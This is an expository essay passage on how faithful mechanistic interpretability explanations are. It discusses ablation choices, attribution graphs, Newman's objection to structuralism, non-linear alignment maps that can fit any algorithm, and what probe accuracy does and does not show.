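A high score is poor evidence that each arrow is true. The whole network scores 1, and adding idle connections to a good circuit doesn't necessarily lower its score. The score also doesn't depend on the labels on the boxes, so changing a label from "detects the past tense" to "detects plurals" leaves it the same. A second measure in the same paper, completeness (unrelated to Bartels's condition), is calculated by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. It is 0 for a perfect circuit, since the rest of the network should not be able to do the task. Completeness helps to find missing parts, but it doesn't test the labels either.

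Testing the arrows one at a time can miss connections that contribute to the network's behavior. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that a median of only 15% of a circuit's connections mattered individually on a task where the network has to work out which person in a sentence receives something. The other 85% may still contribute, because another part of the network may take over when one fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups among a network's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups poorly, scoring between 0.60 and 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5. A method that took account of what else had been ablated scored at least 0.94.

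The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that pruning can find circuits that were not really present in the original network. It also cites earlier work in which similar selection methods got good results on vision tasks from networks with random weights.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The replacement values also matter. Zero ablation sets an activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that 0 is arbitrary, since there is no reason to think it is a neutral value for the network.

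In the network that compares two pairs, zero ablation and mean ablation of h₃ and h₄ lead to opposite answers on every input, although both supposedly remove the same information. Zero ablation makes b 0, so the network treats the second pair as a match. h₃ and h₄ each average 0.25 over all 16 inputs, so mean ablation makes b 0.5, and the network treats the second pair as a mismatch. Its output is then 0.005 ("no") when the first pair matches and 0 ("yes") when it doesn't.

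Similar problems occur in language models. When *Circuit Condensation* used mean ablation instead of its usual resample ablation, circuits for completing a Python function's documentation had an accuracy of 0.00 in two networks and 0.92 in a third. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a set of attention heads that kept much of the network's accuracy when the other heads were set to zero, yet removing that set did comparatively little damage. The paper suggests that other heads were redundant, or that switching them off had removed interference. In either case, high accuracy with the other heads switched off would not show that the network relies on the selected ones.

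Resample ablation keeps activations realistic but can be too lenient, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats its results as an upper bound on what a circuit can do alone. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) similarly reports that activation patching made good scores easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits, and that mean ablation gave more complete ones.

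The choice of ablation method does not always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a network that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made it return to ordinary addition, whether the researchers used zeros, averages or values specific to each example. Such agreement between methods is much better evidence than a single high score.

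### Attribution graphs and replacement networks

Some researchers draw their diagrams from a second network that is easier to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did this for an 18-layer language model. Each layer of the model has attention heads and an MLP, a block of units that processes the information at each word. The researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, with up to 10 million features. A feature is a unit that they hope has a recognisable meaning, such as "the word *digital*", and only about a hundred are active at any one word. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

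With every MLP replaced, the new network predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Later replacements do better in some settings. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for one small network, though on a narrow set of prompts.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original network's. The corrected replacement matches the original's activations and outputs exactly. They compute an attribution graph from this replacement. Its nodes are active features, words of the prompt, error terms and possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node directly contributes to another.

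The exact match is no evidence that the graph is right, because the error terms make up any remaining difference. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, these terms are also specific to one input, so the match does not carry over to other inputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps.

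Ameisen and colleagues therefore intervened on features and compared the effects in the two networks. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original network. The graphs are thus useful for generating hypotheses, especially about nearby effects, but researchers need to test long chains of arrows separately.

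*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement network to a model organism, such as a mouse that biologists study to learn about humans, and objects that matching outputs is only a behavioural test. The objection applies to the 50% figure but is weaker against the intervention results, which concern what happens inside the original network.

### Reading the graphs with Pero and Suárez

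None of these papers uses the philosophers' terms for inaccuracy, but the terms distinguish problems that a single score combines. Fixing the attention patterns leads to abstraction, the omission of something true. Ameisen and colleagues asked a network which year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph traced its answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but omitted how the network had identified the correct option, because that step depended on attention. The researchers had to investigate further to find separate features that seem to mark the correct option.

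A missing arrow between two features in such a graph is ambiguous. One feature may have no direct effect on the other, or a small effect that the researchers pruned to make the graph readable. It may also have an effect through the attention patterns, which the method does not trace. French's framework would class the first case as a relation known not to hold and the last as undetermined. In the pruned case, the researchers chose to leave out a known relation, which is abstraction again.

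The replacement network can be a case of simulation, which omits something true and adds something false about the same elements. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. If the original network works through the longer chain, the cross-layer graph omits its intermediate steps and replaces them with direct effects. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network whose workings were known in advance. The cross-layer transcoder rewrote a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps, and its outputs still matched the network's.

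### Matching an explanation to the network's layers

A natural response is to require an explanation to go through the same stages as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call their version of this requirement Explanatory Faithfulness. An explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's, over some range of inputs. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which concerns only outputs.

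The definition rules out many explanations that happen to give the right answers, but it is weaker than it looks because it compares activations on ordinary inputs and does not mention interventions. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder could reproduce the activations accurately and still use different mechanisms. Their corrected replacement matches every layer exactly on its own prompt, so this definition would count it as completely faithful on that prompt, even where error terms account for most of the match.

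Taken literally, the definition is also too strict. The algorithm for comparing two pairs has no stage for the second hidden layer, and its intermediate values are "same" and "different", while the network's are numbers. We need an alignment map to compare the algorithm with the network. Layers may also be the wrong units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that a language model's representations can span several layers.

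Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Causal abstraction is compatible with this, since one network can have several correct abstractions at different levels of detail, though some are more informative than others. For the network that compares two pairs, a table listing the right output for every input is also an abstraction. The table has no intermediate variables, so no interchange intervention could count against it, and we learn nothing from it about the inside of the network.

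## Why a probe or mapping can fit a network too easily

A mapping is good evidence about a network only if a different network might have lacked it. Structure-preserving mappings can fail this test badly, as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we can know nothing about the unperceived physical world except its structure. Newman replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about it, because if we are free to choose the relation, any collection with the right number of things has any structure we like.

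### Newman's objection with four objects

Take a spoon, a hat, a coin and a leaf, which have nothing to do with one another. Since a relation, for structuralists, is just a list of pairs, we can give these objects the arrangement of the four-part system (1→3, 2→3, 3→4):

R = {spoon→coin, hat→coin, coin→leaf}

Under this relation, the four objects are isomorphic to the system. The chain p→q→r fits them just as well as it fits the system, and meets all of Bartels's conditions. Other lists would arrange the same objects in a ring or a star. If someone claims only that *some* relation gives the objects a certain structure, we learn only that there are four of them.

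Newman answered the objection that a mere list of pairs is not a real relation by showing that a real relation can pick out the same pairs. In his example, four objects are named a, α, β and γ, and the list pairs a with each of the others. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" picks out those pairs. This relation is trivial, but Russell could not exclude it as unimportant, since on his view we know nothing about relations among unperceived events except which events they connect. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested causal proximity.

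Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, make a similar argument for present-day structuralists. A scientific theory specifies what its objects are, such as particles or genes, and which physical relations it is about, so whether those objects have a given structure is a question for research. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, points out that Russell can also be read as saying that we know the structure of the relations between things but not which things they are, and that this knowledge would be far from trivial.

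Newman's objection has little force against the arrows in a circuit diagram. An arrow means that one unit's value is used to calculate another's. Researchers can specify that relation in advance, and nobody can turn four unconnected units into a circuit by listing pairs of them. The objection has more force against the variables of a proposed algorithm, because researchers have to decide which activations count as which variable.

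### Where a network's structure comes from

A mapping of this kind relates one structure to another, but a population of rabbits is not a set of objects with labelled relations. Pero and Suárez agree that a physical thing has a structure only under some description, and they add that every real object has many structures, perhaps infinitely many.

In his 2008 book, van Fraassen gives a pragmatic answer. A theoretical model has to match a data model, which scientists construct by processing and idealising their measurements. He argues that scientists cannot sensibly assert that a theory fits their data model of rabbits but not the rabbits themselves, much as nobody can sensibly assert "it's raining, but I don't believe it". Vos (2021), in *Structuralism and the Quest for Lost Reality*, objects that this argument restricts what scientists can assert but doesn't explain how a mapping could hold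 between a model and something that is not a structure. Frigg and others say instead that the structure comes from a description that abstracts from the physical system.

A neural network avoids much of this difficulty. Researchers know every weight and the order of every calculation, and can record any activation exactly. At this level the target is already a mathematical structure, at least if the explanation concerns the computation and not the chips that run it. But researchers can record activations on only some inputs, so an algorithm that fits their recordings fits something like a data model. It therefore makes sense to say that the algorithm fits the recordings but perhaps not the network, since it may fail on other inputs.

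Nor do the weights come with a list of higher-level variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares two pairs in an odd way. One part, D₁, records whether x₁ equals x₂, but nothing uses the result. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No part of the circuit compares x₃ with x₄ alone. We can still define two new variables:

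B₁ = D₁

B₂ = "same" if D₁ and D₂ agree, and "different" otherwise

On every input, B₂ is "same" exactly when x₃ equals x₄. The circuit therefore translates into the familiar algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. The translation also works for interventions, if we allow complicated ones. To set B₁ to "same" without disturbing B₂, we hold D₁ at "same" and rewire D₂ to compare only x₃ and x₄. Causal abstraction alone does not rule out this translation, though many people would deny that the circuit really follows the algorithm.

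### Any algorithm on any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their alignment maps are reversible functions that convert a layer's activations into an equal number of new variables. To intervene, researchers apply the map, replace some of the new variables with their values on another input, and convert everything back into activations. The map affects what the rest of the network receives, so a flexible map can strongly influence the result of the intervention.

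The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

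Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map that makes every interchange intervention agree with the algorithm. Roughly, each input leaves different activations, so the map can use them to distinguish the inputs involved in a swap. It can then convert the swap into activations that produce the algorithm's answer, because for every answer there are some activations that produce it. Such a map resembles a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting.

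Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on naive accounts of computation, physical systems implement computations far too easily. Many philosophers expected that requiring causal relations to match would block these arguments, but the theorem shows that it does not if any reversible map is allowed. Neither paper mentions Newman, but the problem is much the same, because researchers may choose any variables in the network, just as Newman's critic may choose any relation among the objects.

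### What happened in experiments

Sutter and colleagues first trained small networks, with three layers of 16 units, to compare two pairs of items. With rotations as alignment maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. With a flexible non-linear map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. Only the results with rotations therefore suggested that the network stores the two comparisons in its early layers.

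The most flexible maps also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. The theorem does not cover these networks, because they cannot do the task.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was again to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something, so after "Kristi gave it to" the right answer is the other person's name. The proposed algorithm records the order of the names in a single intermediate variable and uses it to choose the answer. A non-linear map aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised networks from the Pythia family, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest network began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training. Because the accuracy was just as high before the network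 had learned the task, it is not evidence of what the network learned.

One exception to this pattern was in the pair-comparison task, where an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer stayed near 50% with every type of map. After further experiments, Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, since the activations seemed to contain the first item. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

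The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learned map will work on new inputs. The maps generalised to test sentences with names seen in training, but their accuracy was low on test sentences with new names.

### Many explanations of one small network

A mapping can fit a network too easily even when it is not flexible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, and considered only groups of neurons, without rotating or otherwise transforming them. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, meaning ways to assign logical operations to a circuit's neurons consistently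 with their activations.

They also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is true, and accepts either case. The two algorithms together had 159 mappings onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

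As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline stopped at about four.

These counts may be misleading, because many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a task with only four combinations of inputs rules out few explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that having one extra component is a good reason to reject a completely different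 explanation.

They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them support prediction and control. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer the network, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know which algorithm it follows, because two explanations that assign different operations to the same neuron cannot both be right about what that neuron does.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

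A probe maps a layer's activations to labels such as "past" or "present". If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the layer carries information about tense that this type of classifier can extract, but the network itself may not extract it. If different inputs always produce different activations, a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle recover any property of the input from any layer, including properties that have no effect on what the network does.

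*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates unused information with a hypothetical copy of a language model that has one extra neuron. The neuron's value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe could read gender from it perfectly, but because the neuron has no outgoing connections, removing it would never change an output.

Geiger and colleagues set out three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. In the algorithm that compares two pairs, B₂ meets all three. It tracks whether the second pair matches, the answer depends on it, and if we set it to "different" when the pair matches, the answer goes wrong in the expected way. A probe's accuracy is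 evidence only for the first condition. To check the other two, researchers must change the activations and see what the network does.

A probe's accuracy can be misleading even as evidence that a network contains information, if the probe has memorised its training data. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word receives a random label. A probe that learns these labels well has a large capacity for memorising, so its success on a real linguistic property is weaker evidence. Other researchers then measured how accuracy rises with a probe's complexity, or scored probes by how compactly they could describe the labels, counting the description of the probe itself towards the total. Others tried probes that need no labels. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never settled and that alignment maps have revived it. Aryaman Arora and others had already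 applied control tasks to causal abstraction in 2024.

### Restricting the maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. The strictest version matches each variable to particular neurons. Recent evidence makes this version look more realistic than it did to many researchers, who believed that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if we count positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

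This makes neurons better candidates for the parts of an explanation. But each variable may not have its own neuron, because many neurons, each with a single function, could represent it together. In the pair-comparison experiments, maps to individual neurons generally did worst. Méloux and colleagues also found thousands of rival explanations in the small networks they searched, even though the maps used only neurons.

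A looser restriction allows linear maps, such as rotations. The theorem no longer applies, and in the Pythia experiments their accuracy followed the network's own performance much more closely. But the restriction may exclude variables that the network really uses. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, so no linear map can separate the two. In 2025 they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

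Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not have. *Parasite Features* asks whether a map could make it look as if the gender of a subject determined whether the verb is singular or plural, a rule that English lacks. We can see how this might happen by putting numbers on the example of the inert neuron. Let g be that neuron's value, and let n be a value that the network really uses to choose the verb, with "is" below 0 and "are" above it. Then:

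"The man next to the counter": n = −0.5, g = −1

"The woman next to the counter": n = −0.5, g = +1

Suppose a rotation makes the sum n + g one variable and the difference n − g another, up to scale. If we run the sentence about the man and swap in the sum from the sentence about the woman, the sum rises from −1.5 to 0.5 while the difference stays at 0.5. Converting back gives n = 0.5 and g = 0, so the network now writes "are". The swap has carried information from g, which does nothing, into n, which controls the verb. The opposite swap makes n = −1.5, and the network writes "is", as the invented rule requires.

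This map would score perfectly on a test that used only swaps between a man and a woman. In this simple case, the network's ordinary behaviour reveals the mistake, because the network writes "is" after the unaltered sentence about the woman. *Parasite Features* reports such spurious variables in real networks too, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

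### Penalising complicated maps

Researchers could penalize complicated maps instead of forbidding them. The Pythia results offer some support for this. Over the course of the largest network's training, maps with only one or two layers eventually reached perfect alignment, whereas the untrained network had needed more complicated ones. The complexity of the map required therefore seems to reflect something about what the network has learned.

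Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they admit that they cannot formally justify their own inclination to trust the linear results. A comparison with an untrained network would help somewhat, because if the same type of map does equally well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence of learning.

### Predicting new cases

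Geiger and colleagues think the right restrictions depend on what an explanation is for. If the aim is only to control a network on a fixed set of inputs, they are inclined to accept even complicated translations, because these show how to produce the intended effects. But researchers usually want to know what the network will do on inputs they have not tried.

Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we explain this by an algorithm that compares each pair separately. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the internal state we took to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness within a narrower range of things. Geiger and colleagues cite similar work on language models, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict behaviour on variants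 of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

The experiment with unfamiliar names shows how such a test can expose an overfitted map. Using this test is better than banning all non-linear maps, because a non-linear variable that the network actually uses could pass it. But when a prediction fails, researchers still have to determine whether the network handles the new input differently or the map fails to detect the same variable in that input.

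This test has much in common with the inferential conception of representation, because checking an algorithm's predictions on new cases means checking a sample of the conclusions that must all be true for an explanation to be completely faithful in Contessa's sense. Geiger and colleagues go further than Suárez by suggesting why some algorithms lead to true conclusions. An algorithm's predictions are likely to hold in new cases when its variables correspond to states that the network itself uses in its computation.

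Researchers also have to test what the map predicts about interventions, preferably of a kind they did not use to fit it. Success on new inputs alone is weak evidence about how the network works internally, since a complete table of right answers would pass the same test. For example, if gender really controlled the verb through the added neuron, changing that neuron alone should sometimes change the verb, and it never does.
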